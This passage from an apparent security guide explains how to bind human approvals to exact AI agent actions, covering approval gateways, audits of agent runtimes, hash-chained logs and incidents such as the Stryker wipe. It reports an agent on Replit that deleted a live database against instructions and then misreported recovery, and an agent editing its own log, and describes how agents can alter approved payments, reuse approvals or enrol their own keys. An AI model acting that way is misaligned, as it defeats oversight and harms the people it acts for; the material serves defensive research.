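The same command enforces the expiry time. Suppose Dana approves the payment, but the agent crashes and doesn't restart until the evening. She may have paid Alder herself by then, so an approval that expired at half past two should no longer work.

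The policy can also change between approval and execution. *Loopjacking* (Kumar, 2026) recommends checking the current policy just before execution. If the firm's administrator has suspended payments to Alder since Dana approved one, the gateway should refuse to execute it.

After the gateway marks the approval as used, its connection to the bank might fail before it receives confirmation of the payment. Trying again might pay Alder twice, and giving up might leave the invoice unpaid. Santos-Grueiro, whose gate also uses up a single-use permission before it acts, leaves this problem to the software that connects the gateway to the outside service. The usual solution is for the gateway to send a unique number with each payment and for the bank to ignore any payment whose number it has already processed. The gateway can then safely try again with the same number.

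ASU can also leave execution to the service. The gateway then issues a short-lived signed token containing the digest, the intended service, an expiry time and a unique number. This protects against unapproved actions only if the service checks that the request matches the digest and accepts each number only once.

This adds little delay. Kodathala and colleagues measured about 3.5 milliseconds for the gateway to handle a request that needs approval and about the same to verify the signature, not counting network delay or the time Dana takes to decide.

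### Why the agent's second copy does not count

When the agent returns with the reference number, it may send the payment details again. ASU computes their digest and refuses the request if the digest differs from the approved one. If the digests match, ASU still executes its own stored record.

A language model that writes the request a second time may round the amount or take the account number from a different invoice by mistake. A compromised agent may change the details on purpose. Comparing the agent's request with the approved one catches both kinds of change, but if another program can alter the agent's copy after the comparison, executing that copy is unsafe. Executing the stored record of the approved request avoids that risk.

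Kodathala and colleagues simulated several attacks that begin after the user has given approval. In one, the agent changed the arguments. In another, it reused an approval to make an $80 payment twice. In a third, the target of a file link changed before the action executed. All three succeeded in every trial when the approval covered a whole run of the agent, and none succeeded against ASU. A one-time passcode didn't stop the changed arguments or the redirected link. These outcomes follow from the designs, so the simulation mainly confirms that ASU's code works as described.

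Kumar found the same failure in released versions of Agno, an open-source framework for building agents. Its server, AgentOS, can hold an action until an administrator approves it. The test user could start and continue a run but couldn't approve anything. The administrator approved a mock transfer of 20 units to a known vendor. The user then continued the run with a transfer of 2,000 units to a different destination, and AgentOS executed it. This happened in all five trials on each of seven releases, the latest of which was 3.0.9. Without an approval to reuse, the larger transfer failed.

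AgentOS checked that the run was no longer waiting for approval and that the call's identifier matched, but it didn't compare the call's arguments with those in the approval record, which still described the transfer of 20 units. When Kumar added that comparison, the altered transfer failed and the approved one still worked.

A system can also prevent changes to an approved request instead of detecting them. LangGraph's Agent Server, another widely used product, executed an altered transfer in 12 tested versions, but only when the policy let someone other than the approver edit the pending request. Forbidding those edits solved the problem. This works as long as roles stay separate, but comparing the approved arguments with those about to be executed is the more general fix because it also catches changes made by someone who is allowed to make them.

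### An audit of agent runtimes

To find out how common the problem is, Kodathala and colleagues examined ten agent runtimes. They ran tests on nine of them and reviewed the tenth, OpenClaw, from its code. Because they assessed two separate approval features in both CrewAI and AutoGen, their results fill twelve rows. They could measure binding, meaning whether the approved action is the one that executes, in eight:

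| Runtime | Version | Executes only what was approved | Approval works only once |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 0.23.1 | Yes | Not after a rollback |
| AutoGen (code approval) | 0.7.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Model Context Protocol Python SDK | 2.3.0 | Yes | Not applicable |
| Google ADK | 2.12.0 | Partly | Not after a rollback |
| LangGraph | 1.2.15 | No | Not after a rollback |
| Agno | 3.1.3 | No | Not after a rollback |
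| Pydantic AI | 2.56.0 | No | Not after a rollback |
| CrewAI (check before each tool call) | 1.15.27 | No | Yes |

A runtime failed if anyone able to resume a paused run, or a program running after the approval check, could change what executed. Google ADK rejected all five mismatched confirmations but got a partial mark because someone who could write to its session database could still replace the arguments. In CrewAI, a later piece of the developer's own code can alter arguments that an earlier piece has approved, a gap the researchers rated as low severity.

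The runtimes that passed used different methods. OpenAI's software ties each call's identifier to one set of arguments and rejects a resumed run whose arguments differ. Kumar found the same behaviour in two earlier versions. The Model Context Protocol software keeps the arguments on the server, where the client can't edit them, but that doesn't help a user who was shown a misleading approval prompt.

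The failures after a rollback have one cause. A runtime saves its state when it pauses so that it can recover from a crash, and in five of the eight rows, that state included the record that an approval had been used. Restoring an earlier copy marked the approval as unused again, and the action executed a second time. The gateway should store the list of used approvals where restoring a run doesn't change it.

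The audit covers each runtime's standard approval feature. Developers can close several of the gaps by saving each approval with its own nonce and letting only a trusted service resume runs.

OpenClaw fixed a related fault well before the audit. Version 2026.2.23 showed the approver only part of a command, and 2026.2.24 compares the whole command and rejects a mismatch. Kodathala and colleagues repeated their test on Agno versions 3.0.9, 3.0.10 and 3.1.3. Altered arguments got through on all three, although 3.1.3 no longer executed the same approved call twice in normal use.

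Agno's changelog reports a fix for another gap, in which a second action that needed approval could execute under the approval for the first. According to Releasebot's *Agno Release Notes* (2026), version 3.1.12, released on 29 October, checks approvals for Claude and Codex agents running inside Agno against the exact action requested. The notes for versions 3.1.9 to 3.2.1, the last dated 17 November, list no such check for ordinary Agno agents. They do list a fix that stops a double click on an approval in Slack from executing a tool twice, so an approval can be reused even without an attacker. According to Agno's documentation, the application is responsible for controlling who may access a session and its pending approvals, which is an important safeguard until a release compares an action's arguments with those approved.

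A company can test its own version as Kumar suggests, by confirming that the approved action still works, then changing one important detail after approval and checking that the action fails or needs new approval. Used and expired approvals should fail too. The test has to examine what reached the receiving service, since a success or error message from the runtime may not reflect what executed.

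### When the approved command does more than it says

Even if the approved text and the executed text are identical, the effect can be larger than the approver expected. Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, tested this on version 2.1.197 of Claude Code. There was no attacker, and every task was harmless. Wang looked for six kinds of mismatch between an approval and what followed from it, and tested one kind in two ways:

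| Kind of mismatch | What happened | Valid runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | An approved test command read a file the approval didn't mention | 20 | 100% |
| Session | A later session used a saved approval | 20 | 100% |
| Agent | A sub-agent used the main agent's approval | 19 | 95% |
| Tool (different tool) | The agent used a command for web access approved only for another tool | 19 | 0% |
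| Tool (same name) | A different program ran under the approved command's name | 20 | 100% |
| Arguments | An approved commit included an extra file | 20 | 45% |
| Description | The text describing a command left out the file it affected | 20 | 10% |

In the clearest case, an approved command committed a file that the approval wasn't meant to cover. Wang approved one exact command, `git commit -m "wip"`, which saves a chosen set of changes in Git, a system that tracks changes to code. But the project also had a hook, a script that Git runs automatically before each commit, and this one added every changed file. As a result, the commit included a file of scratch notes in nine of 20 runs.

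The extra file was committed every time the approved command ran, so the 45% figure understates how reliable the hook was. In ten of the other 11 runs, the agent tried a safer commit that named only the intended file, and Claude Code refused because the text didn't match the approved command. These were the only commits the permission check blocked. In the remaining run, the agent never tried to commit.

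The failure in the test with a substituted program had a similar cause. Claude Code checked the name of the command, but the computer's settings determined which program that name started. In one run, the substituted program wrote to a file when the model used it to read. The model later refused to write to that file itself, reasoning that its permission covered only reading.

Some of the other rates depend on Wang's own rules about what an approval covers, and Wang didn't ask users what they thought they had agreed to. Someone who chooses "always allow" may well want the approval to apply in later sessions. Wang also wrote that saved approval into the settings instead of recording one from a real earlier session. The description test checked only whether a file's name appeared in the text. Wang set up the hook and the substituted program, so the rates don't show how often such mismatches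 occur in ordinary projects.

### A token that checks the recorded fields

Wang proposed a fix called Approval Token. When someone approves an action, a separate program computes an authentication code from seven fields: the principal, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry. Before each later call, the program checks that the fields still match. If an approval covers a pattern of commands, the arguments field contains the pattern, because nobody knows the exact command yet.

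Wang applied the token to 118 recorded runs. Agent mismatches fell from 95% to zero, and session mismatches fell from 100% to zero. The check detects these mismatches because each sub-agent and each new session has its own identifier. Six live runs gave the same result.

The token had no effect on the test command that read an extra file. It reduced the share of commits with extra files only from 45% to 40%. The token required an exact match, so it blocked one run in which the agent had added a second command after the approved one. In the other eight runs, all seven fields were correct, but the hook added the file after the check had finished, and no field recorded what the hook would do. Wang didn't test the token on the substituted program, but the fields would have matched there too.

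Adding more detail to the arguments wouldn't help, since they never changed. Checking the project for changes after approval wouldn't help either, because the hook was there from the start. Wang concludes that somebody has to work out the command's effects before approving it, which the study leaves for future work.

Santos-Grueiro's gate does this only for changes to a code repository. It authorises the resulting change, which is defined by the starting version, each file's path, and its contents before and after. For Wang's commit, a gateway could run the hook on an isolated copy, show the approver the files that the commit would contain, including the scratch notes, and then save exactly that result. Doing the same for commands in general is much harder, because a command may contact other computers or behave differently the second time it runs.

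ASU has the same limit because its digest covers the requested action but not everything a program does afterwards. Dana's payment is an easier case because its main effects are all in the record and the bank has no hook that adds a second payee.

The token also needs better protection and more testing. The pilot kept its secret key in a file that the agent's user account could read, so it didn't meet the independence requirement. None of the six live sessions finished its task after the token blocked it, partly because of how Wang had designed the tasks. Wang didn't test whether the token can allow a legitimate sub-agent while blocking an unauthorised one. A firm that wants sub-agents to use an approval could name them in the approval.

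### What the formal proof establishes

Tests can only try the attacks that somebody thought of, so Kodathala and colleagues also modeled ASU in the protocol checker Tamarin. In their model, the agent can make any request, write any explanation, see every reply and signature, and send any message to the gateway, in an unlimited number of sessions.

The proof relies on three assumptions:

- **The person reads the trusted fields.** Dana decides from the details the gateway shows, not from the agent's explanation.
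- **Enrolment is closed.** Only the person who holds the device can register the first key in Dana's name.
- **The displaying page is honest.** The page shows the same action that it asks the phone to sign.

Not every guarantee depends on all three:

| Guarantee | Assumptions it needs |
|---|---|
| The person approved the action before it executed | All three |
| The person's phone signed exactly the action that executed | Closed enrolment |
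| An outsider can verify what the person's phone signed | Closed enrolment |
| Each ordinary approval leads to at most one execution | None |

The last guarantee does not depend on assumptions about people or pages because the gateway enforces it by itself. When the researchers removed the step that marks an approval as used, only that guarantee failed.

They then dropped the assumptions one at a time, and Tamarin found an attack in every case. If the person relies on the explanation, the agent can describe a payment of 5 to Alice while requesting a payment of 500 to an attacker. The person agrees, and the phone signs the larger payment. The signature still accurately records what the phone signed, but it no longer shows what the person meant to approve.

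A dishonest page can have a similar effect by displaying one payment and passing the phone the challenge for another. Dana's bank could later prove that her phone signed the payment to the attacker, but not that she saw that payment. This distinction matters in a dispute because a valid signature alone could make an innocent approver look responsible.

Open enrolment does the most damage, because it allows enrolment squatting, in which the agent approves its own requests with its own key. The first three guarantees in the table then fail, along with the limits on standing grants. Dana can't prevent this by reading the card carefully, because the gateway never sends her one. Firms should therefore secure enrolment before putting much effort into the card's design.

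A company can help secure two of these assumptions by controlling enrolment with one-time codes and protecting the page that displays requests, but it can't ensure the third, that Dana reads the card.

All 53 statements the researchers checked came out as expected, including those they expected to fail. These results apply only to the model, so a programming error in the roughly 5,600 lines of the real gateway could still break a guarantee. The model also assumes that the gateway and the phone are uncompromised, and it leaves out nonces and expiry times. Omitting nonces is harmless because each approval in the model already has a unique reference number. That number doesn't stop an agent from using an approval hours too late, though, so whoever installs such a gateway should test expiry separately.

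## Approving configuration changes and administrator requests

Dana's approval protects the payment to Alder only while the gateway's settings are correct. They determine which phone counts as hers, which payments need her approval, how much the agent may spend in a day and who can change these settings. An attacker who can change them may be able to make a fraudulent payment without Dana's approval.

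A bad setting affects every request that follows, whereas a bad payment loses the firm money only once. If an attacker switches off logging, for example, nobody may be able to work out later what happened.

Software also has to enforce the settings, because an agent can ignore instructions. UT Austin's lecture slides describe a July 2025 incident involving SaaStr, a network for software founders, and an agent on the programming platform Replit. The user had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing, but it altered the live database, erasing records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. It then wrongly reported that nobody could restore them. The instruction was only text that the model could ignore, and no person saw the exact change before it happened.

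### Approving an exact difference

Suppose Dana's firm has grown and now has three administrators, Ines, Marek and Jonas. Ines wants to raise the agent's daily limit from 2,000 to 3,000 euros so it can pay the year-end invoices. The gateway compares her request with its current settings and builds this record, in which the digests are invented and shortened:

```json
{
  "operation": "settings.change",
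  "requester": "firm-staff/ines",
  "target": "payment-gateway/settings",
  "current_digest": "7c41...e09b",
  "difference": [
    {"setting": "daily_limit_eur", "from": "2000", "to": "3000"},
    {"setting": "version", "from": "41", "to": "42"}
  ],
  "new_digest": "b85f...2d16",
  "expires": "2026-12-04T16:00:00Z"
}
```

The two digests cover the complete settings before and after the change. Marek can't tell from a digest what would change, so his phone shows him the difference in words. He signs the digest of the whole record. The gateway has to work out the difference itself, because a requester who supplied it could leave out a line.

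Before applying the change, the gateway checks both digests. This function does so with the `digest` function from the earlier example:

```python
def apply_change(settings, approval):
    if digest(settings) != approval["current_digest"]:
        raise ValueError("settings have changed: ask again")
    new = dict(settings)
    for change in approval["difference"]:
        new[change["setting"]] = change["to"]
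    if digest(new) != approval["new_digest"]:
        raise ValueError("result differs from the approved settings")
    return new
```

The gateway must also check Marek's signature and the expiry time. As with payments, it must make the comparison and the change in one indivisible step.

Suppose Marek approves the higher limit at 14:10. At 14:15, before Ines's change takes effect, Jonas completes a different approved change, which raises the amount above which a payment needs Dana's approval from 50 to 500 euros. Either change might be reasonable alone, but with both, a compromised agent could make six payments of 500 euros a day without anyone approving them. When Marek agreed to the higher limit, Dana still had to approve every payment above 50 euros.

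Jonas's change gives the settings a new digest, so the gateway refuses to apply Ines's change and Marek's approval lapses. Checking only the daily limit, which Ines wanted to change, would have missed the problem because the limit was still 2,000 euros. The version number covers the case where somebody changes a setting and later changes it back. Without it, the old digest would match again and a lapsed approval would become usable.

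UT Austin's slides recommend that the software prepare a new approval request after such a mismatch and never reuse the old one. Marek then sees the higher limit beside the new 500-euro threshold and can decide again. This could happen often in a busy system, so the digest should leave out settings that don't affect security, such as the display language.

### Two people, not two accounts

Under the two-person rule, the person who requests a change can't be the one who approves it. A gateway that compares only account names enforces this poorly. Ines might have an everyday account and an administrator account, and her agent might have a third. All three act on her authority, so if one of them approves a request from another, no second person has approved the change.

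The gateway therefore needs a record of which person each account and agent belongs to. It should refuse an approval if the request came from one of the approver's own accounts or agents, and accept one only from a device that the approver has enrolled. The device requirement also prevents Marek's agent from answering in his place. A language model can screen the request for him, but it shouldn't count as the second person.

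If an attacker has taken over Ines's account, Marek is the only honest person checking the change. If he wrongly accepts one harmful request in five, the attack succeeds 20% of the time. Also requiring Jonas's approval would reduce that to 4% if Jonas makes mistakes at the same rate as Marek and independently of him. If both rely on the same misleading summary, as Bybit's three approvers relied on one website, the extra approval may add very little protection.

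A firm with only one administrator can't apply the rule by itself. It could ask an outside accountant to approve the most important changes, or delay them long enough for the owner to notice and cancel any she didn't request.

### Multi Admin Approval in Microsoft Intune

Companies use Microsoft Intune to manage employees' laptops and phones remotely. An Intune administrator can install software on thousands of devices or erase them. Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* describes an optional control that requires a second administrator to approve a change before it takes effect.

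The control can cover apps, scripts, administrator roles and commands to wipe, retire or delete a device. It can also cover the approval policies themselves, so that no administrator can switch the control off alone. Microsoft extended the control to device configuration and compliance policies in February 2026. The requester submits a change with a written justification, a member of the approver group accepts or rejects it, and the requester then completes the approved change. Requests expire if nobody processes them within three days. Nobody can approve their own request, even with one of the most powerful administrator accounts.

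Intune accepts only one pending request for each object, which avoids competing edits to the same policy. However, an approver's decision may also depend on settings outside that policy, as Marek's did. Microsoft describes the requirement as a second administrative account, so the company has to make sure that a different person controls that account.

Intune doesn't notify approvers of new requests. Microsoft advises people with urgent requests to contact an approver directly, and in March 2026 it told a customer who complained about the lack of notifications that it was looking into them. Without notifications, approvers will get calls and messages asking for quick approval, and an impostor would send the same kind of message. An approver should treat such a message only as a reminder to open the list of requests, and should judge the change itself instead of the justification, which the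 requester wrote.

### The Stryker device wipe

On 11 March 2026 an attack on Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment, disrupted its ordering, manufacturing and shipping worldwide. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) say that the attack affected the company's internal Microsoft environment and that its medical products remained safe to use. Stryker first reported no sign of malware, but on 23 March it disclosed that the attackers had used a malicious file to run commands and hide their activity.

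CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, cited the attack in an alert about attempts to misuse device-management systems. With contributions from Microsoft and Stryker, the agency urged companies to require a second administrator to approve device wipes and changes to roles, scripts and configurations. The Justice Department said a website run by Iran's intelligence ministry had claimed a "destructive malware attack" on an unnamed medical technology company.

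The wipe is better documented in press reports and court papers. According to The Record's *FBI takes down leak sites tied to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence*, the attackers used Intune's own wipe command. Court documents describe a Stryker employee at a Maryland hospital whose device was wiped, and clinicians who had to fall back on radio and verbal descriptions. The number of devices wiped is uncertain. The Record reports more than 200,000, as the attackers claimed, while Cybersecurity Dive reports thousands.

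If the attackers controlled one administrator account, a required second approval would have held up the wipe. An approver who saw a request to erase thousands of working devices would very probably have refused it. CISA's alert doesn't reveal whether Stryker had turned this control on.

However, the attackers may have had more than one account. TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices* cites an unnamed source who said they took over an Intune administrator's account and used it to create a new Global Administrator, the most powerful kind of account in Microsoft's identity system. Reinhard (2026), in *Multi Admin Approval in Intune*, argues that second approvals would have stopped the wipe, but warns that they can't contain a compromised Global Administrator. If the unnamed source is right, second approvals would have helped only if someone else had also had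 to approve the new Global Administrator.

Requiring a second approver for wipes would not have prevented the break-in or any data theft, since neither needed a wipe command. The account of how the attackers got in may change, because Stryker's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter describes the investigation as ongoing.

Three days after the attack, Microsoft (2026) published advice that covers more of these gaps. It recommends limiting administrators to the permissions and devices their jobs require, granting the strongest roles only for a limited time and requiring logins that resist phishing. An administrator who can manage devices in only one region can't wipe the whole company's devices, even if an approver makes a mistake.

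### Requests by phone or chat

Attackers can bypass an approval system if a help desk will reset a password for anyone who asks. The cleaning-products company Clorox alleges that this happened to it on 11 August 2023. Cognizant, an outside contractor, had run its help desk for over a decade, according to The Record.

Insurance Journal (2025) describes a call transcript from Clorox's lawsuit against Cognizant in which the caller said he had no password and couldn't connect, and the help-desk worker offered to provide one. According to SecurityWeek, Clorox also alleges that Cognizant's staff reset the caller's second login factors over several calls without checking who was calling. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow range of help-desk services, which it had performed reasonably. These are claims in a lawsuit, not court findings.

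According to Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025), Clorox's procedure required Cognizant staff to send callers to a self-service reset tool. If the tool was unavailable, staff had to ask for the caller's user name and manager's name, and email the employee and the manager after the reset. Cognizant repeatedly assured Clorox that its staff followed these steps.

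Even if they had, a colleague or a careful outsider could learn both names, and the emails would arrive only after the caller had the password. The reset system also apparently let a worker skip every check. A call-back can supply better evidence, and software can withhold the reset until a worker has recorded the result:

1. The worker writes down the account and the requested change, then ends the call without changing anything.
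2. The worker finds the employee's phone number in the personnel records. The number must have been there for some time, such as 30 days. A number that the caller supplies or that appears on the help desk's phone doesn't count.
3. The worker calls that number and asks what the employee requested, without mentioning the request first.
4. If the employee knows nothing about it, the worker refuses the request and alerts the security team.
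5. If the employee confirms it, the software issues a one-time code for setting a new password and notifies the employee's manager and existing devices.

How long a number has been on file matters because attackers may change contact details once they get in. At Clorox, they changed the phone numbers that received login codes, according to TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach*. The help desk should therefore take numbers from records that an employee's ordinary login can't edit. To change the phone number itself, the employee should appear in person or have a manager who knows them vouch for them.

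A call-back shows that someone can answer the employee's phone, but not that the speaker is the employee. A thief may have the phone or have persuaded the phone company to transfer the number. That risk may be acceptable for an ordinary account with few permissions. For an administrator's account or a device used to approve requests, another administrator should also approve the reset.

Requests by chat need the same treatment. A message from Ines's account shows only that somebody controls the account, and asking "Is that really you?" in the same chat repeats the mistake that the agents Doug and Mira made with Andy. An AI agent that answers help-desk messages can collect the details, but it shouldn't have permission to reset anything.

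### Malicious agent templates

An administrator can also make a harmful change while using a real account on a real website. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) describes Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, which gives AI agents their own identities in a company's directory. Each agent comes from a template, called a blueprint, that holds the credentials its agents use to log in. Each agent's identity holds its permissions. Datadog Security Labs explains that one blueprint can be installed in many organisations and create agents in each.

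The security company Proofpoint has shown how an attacker could exploit this arrangement. According to TechRadar's *New 'BluePhishing' scam sees criminals spoof AI agents*, the attacker creates a template in an organisation they control and sends an administrator at another company a link to approve it. The link opens a genuine Microsoft page. If the administrator approves, the template can create up to 250 agent identities in that company, and the attacker can use them to reach whatever the permissions allow. The article describes a demonstration by researchers and mentions no victims, although its headline refers to criminals.

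The administrator lacks independent evidence that the company wants this agent from this supplier. A persuasive message isn't such evidence, and neither is the template's name, which its maker chose. The usual advice to check the web address doesn't help, and neither would a passkey, because the real administrator is approving on the real site.

Proofpoint reported in 2025 that Microsoft was changing its default settings so that outside applications would need an administrator's consent. The change keeps ordinary employees from approving a malicious application, but it gives attackers more reason to target administrators.

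A company can require two administrators to approve every template from outside. The second should get the template's identifier from the supplier, through a contact the company already has, and compare it with the identifier on the request. The approval should also describe the change in enough detail for an administrator to judge it. Instead of just "Allow Invoice Helper", it should state that an outside organisation will hold the credentials and may create up to 250 agents, which may read all mail. If the company needs only one agent, the approval should cover only one.

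Proofpoint recommends restricting who can consent to outside agents, limiting permissions and watching the audit log for new templates and agents. A template keeps the same identifier in every organisation that accepts it, so once one company identifies a malicious template, others can search for it. Datadog Security Labs notes that Microsoft's administration site lists the permissions of each installed template and agent, so administrators can also review what they have already allowed.

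### Replacing a lost device

If Marek loses his phone, he can no longer approve anything, and someone else may be able to use it. An impostor who wants to approve changes as Marek would also claim to have lost the phone, so the identity check before enrolling a replacement has to be as strict as at first enrolment.

Removing a device and adding one carry different risks, so they can follow different timetables. A firm's rules might look like this:

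| Change | Who must agree | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend a lost phone | Its owner or any administrator | At once |
| Enrol a replacement for an ordinary approver | One administrator, after checking identity | After 24 hours |
| Enrol a replacement for an administrator | Two other administrators, after checking identity | After 72 hours |
| Cancel a pending replacement | The owner or any administrator | At once |

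Suspension has to be quick because a thief may have the phone. An impostor could misuse suspension to lock Marek out, which would be a nuisance, but the administrators could reverse it and it wouldn't let the impostor approve anything. Adding a new device should wait because an impostor could use that device to approve requests.

The delay is useful only if the right people hear about the request. The gateway should send a notice to all administrators, Marek's other devices and his phone number on file, with the device's details and a way to cancel. If it sent only an email to Marek, someone who had taken over his mailbox could delete it. The gateway should also send the notice directly, not through an agent that summarises messages for the administrators.

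These rules need at least three administrators. Intune requires only two administrator accounts for second approvals, but with only two administrators, one lost device or a week's holiday could leave nobody to approve urgent changes, and requests would expire after three days. People would then probably share accounts or turn the control off.

### Emergency access

An approval system can also leave nobody able to approve changes. Microsoft warns that this can happen in Intune if a company creates a policy requiring approval for all role changes before its approvers have the roles they need. Giving them those roles then requires an approval that nobody can give. Microsoft recommends setting up and checking everything else before protecting roles, which avoids the problem. Its remedy is to remove the policy, wait a few minutes, correct the roles and create the policy again. While the policy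 is off, one administrator can change roles alone, so the others should know about it and check the roles afterwards.

Companies often keep an emergency account, known as a break-glass account, for such cases. Microsoft recommends writing down the emergency procedure in advance and requiring a review after each use. UT Austin's slides recommend stronger identity checks and logging on this route than on the normal one. They also warn against treating an approver's unavailability as permission to proceed, because an attacker could then wait until the approvers were asleep.

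For Dana's firm, the emergency credential could be a security key kept where no agent can reach it, in a safe that takes two people to open. Using the key would immediately alert every administrator and give access for one hour. The emergency account could restore an administrator's access or return the gateway to its last approved settings, but it couldn't raise a spending limit or switch off the log, since neither is needed to get the firm working again.

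The gateway should save the digest and a full copy of its settings when the emergency begins. The next working day, an administrator who didn't use the account compares that copy with the current settings and approves or reverses each difference. Until the review is finished, the gateway can keep refusing changes to administrators, devices and spending limits, so a mistake made in a hurry doesn't become the basis for later approvals.

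## Keeping an audit record of who approved what

An administrator reviewing an emergency, or a bank answering a complaint about a payment, has to reconstruct events from the surviving records. If the agent wrote those records, the reviewer has only the agent's account of its own conduct. In the British hacking exercise described earlier, an agent edited the record of its past activity to make it look harmless. The gateway should write the log and store it where the agent can't access it.

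### What an entry holds

For Alder's payment, the gateway writes one entry when the request arrives, another when Dana decides and a third when the bank answers. It never changes an entry after writing it, so it links the three by the approval's reference number, `approval-5521`. Together they hold this information, with invented times, digest and payment number:

| Field | Alder's payment |
|---|---|
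| Principal | `bank-login/customer-20417` (Dana) |
| Agent and session | `firm-agents/invoice-agent`, `session-8831` |
| Approver and key | Dana, using the passkey she enrolled on 12 October 2026 |
| Action record | The full record, with 480.00 EUR and Alder's account number |
| Digest of that record | `a3d9...71c4` |
| What the phone displayed | The card's text and the version of the page that drew it |
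| Decision | Approved, with the phone's signature and the nonce |
| Times (UTC) | Requested 14:12:05, approved 14:13:40, paid 14:13:52 |
| Result | The bank accepted the payment |
| Object changed | Bank payment `P-77310` |

The log has to include the card's text because a later version of the page might display the same record differently. The last field lets an investigator find what changed. It would hold the message's identifier for an email and the new version number for a settings change.

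Refused requests need entries too, since a run of refusals may be the first sign of an attack. Ganesan's Agent Authenticator logs each refusal with its reason, such as an action outside the agent's mandate.

Draft standards require less. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) lists the minimum that an agent's audit log should record, including the agent, the person it acts for, the tool, the requested action, the decision and the time. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the minimum omits details such as the recipient. A log that met the minimum could show that Dana's agent made an approved payment without showing who got the money.

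*Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes a signed record of each decision with a digest of the request, followed by a second record with a digest of what the system sent. An auditor can compare the two. The existing implementation doesn't yet record which person the agent is acting for.

### Chaining the entries

Someone with access to the log's database could change the account number in an old entry. A hash chain reveals this by making each entry's digest depend on all the entries before it. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, an earlier gateway by ASU's lead author, uses this formula:

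*h*ₙ = SHA-256(*h*ₙ₋₁, *n*, *e*ₙ)

Here *e*ₙ is the entry in standard form, *n* is its number and *h*ₙ₋₁ is the value computed for the previous entry. The chain starts from a fixed value, *h*₀. This function does the calculation with the `digest` function from the earlier example and returns the last value, called the head:

```python
def head(entries):
    link = "0" * 64
    for number, entry in enumerate(entries, start=1):
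        link = digest({"previous": link, "number": number,
                       "entry": entry})
    return link
```

Suppose somebody later replaces Alder's account number in the second entry. The values below are invented and shortened:

| Entry | Value stored in the log | Value recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent requests the payment | `4be2` | `4be2` |
| 2. Dana approves it | `91fc` | `d07a` |
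| 3. Bank makes it | `2c68` | `e5b3` |

A program that checks the log finds that entry 2 no longer matches its stored value. If the intruder overwrites that value with `d07a`, the check fails at entry 3 instead, because the gateway computed `2c68` from `91fc`. To hide the change, the intruder has to recompute every later value, which produces a different head.

### Deleted endings and complete rewrites

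Anyone who controls the whole log can do that. ASU makes it harder by including a secret key in the calculation, so an intruder without the key can't produce valid values. But whoever holds the key still can. If Dana disputes a payment and her bank runs the gateway, the bank holds the key and is also a party to the dispute. As *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes, a log that an operator runs on its own systems still requires trust in the operator.

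The chain also can't reveal that its latest entries are missing. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system with such a log, points out that a valid chain stays valid when entries are removed from its end. If somebody deleted entry 3, the first two would still pass the check, and it would look as if Dana had approved a payment that the bank never made.

To address both problems, the gateway regularly sends a checkpoint with the current head and the number of entries to someone outside its operator's control, such as the firm's accountant. The accountant signs, dates and keeps it. A checkpoint that records head `2c68` and three entries exposes both the rewritten log, whose head is `e5b3`, and the shortened log, which has only two entries. The checkpoint reveals no details of Dana's payments.

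Entries written since the last checkpoint remain exposed. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026), which analyses a keyed log for autonomous agents, limits this exposure by making a checkpoint on every pass through the agent's working loop. Before making a large payment, a gateway could wait for the accountant's system to confirm a checkpoint.

Ganesan proposes that the authenticator include the current head in every signed request, so that each service the agent uses would hold a copy. The authenticator would also register heads with a public log and send a signed signal at regular intervals, so that a missing signal would show that somebody had stopped it. Nobody has built this yet.

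### Receipts that an outsider can check

A receipt is a signed record that a particular key approved a particular action record. It needs a public-key signature, which a court can check with the public key alone. A shared-key code would also let Dana's bank notice tampering, but it would prove little to the court, because the bank could have computed the code itself.

Kodathala's earlier gateway issued shared-key receipts as QR codes. On average, 94% still verified across eight kinds of handling, including screenshots and compression, while a signature over the image file failed after any change to the file. That advantage comes from the QR code, which could carry a public-key signature just as well. When Kodathala and colleagues replaced the passkey with a shared key in their formal model of ASU, only the guarantee of proof to an outsider failed.

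An investigator can check an ASU receipt offline with the approver's public key and the gateway's web identifier. They also need the enrolment record, because a signature doesn't show whose key made it.

None of the ten agent runtimes that Kodathala and colleagues audited produced such a receipt. The runtimes with an approval feature stored approvals as unsigned flags in the run's saved state, so an outsider cannot tell a genuine approval from one added later. This finding comes from reading the software's interfaces, not from testing it.

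*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for general activity records. None of the 16 frameworks it examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. A language model read each framework's code, and a second model from another vendor also found no such record.

Push-approval apps on phones don't produce such receipts either. Breckenridge and colleagues note that popular apps tie the user's answer to an identifier chosen by the service, not to the message the user saw.

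### Signed, seen and understood

A valid receipt and a sound enrolment record together show that Dana's key signed the payment, even if the approval page falsely displayed something else.

To show that she saw the payment, the investigator also needs evidence that the page or app was genuine and unaltered at the time. The log contains only the gateway's copy of the card text it sent, which doesn't prove what her screen displayed. A fingerprint doesn't prove this either. On Android, according to Breckenridge and colleagues, the secure hardware receives confirmation that the fingerprint matched but no information about what was on the screen. The prompt that Google withdrew would have helped, because the secure hardware signed the message along with a digest of what it displayed.

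A log can't prove that Dana understood what she saw, though timing offers a little evidence. If she approved one second after the card opened, she can hardly have read it, but if she took 40 seconds, she may just have been distracted. Planting harmful requests, as in Anthropic's test of coding prompts, measures how careful approvers are in general but can't show what Dana was thinking on 4 December.

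Even the first claim weakens if Dana can copy her private key out of the phone, since she could give the copy to her agent and later blame the agent for an approval she made herself. Her signature and the agent's would be equally valid, so nobody could disprove her story. If the agent really had used a copy, she couldn't prove that either. Ganesan recommends that approvers use passkeys that can't leave the device. The gateway should keep the manufacturer's evidence of this with the enrolment record.

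### Tracing a disputed payment

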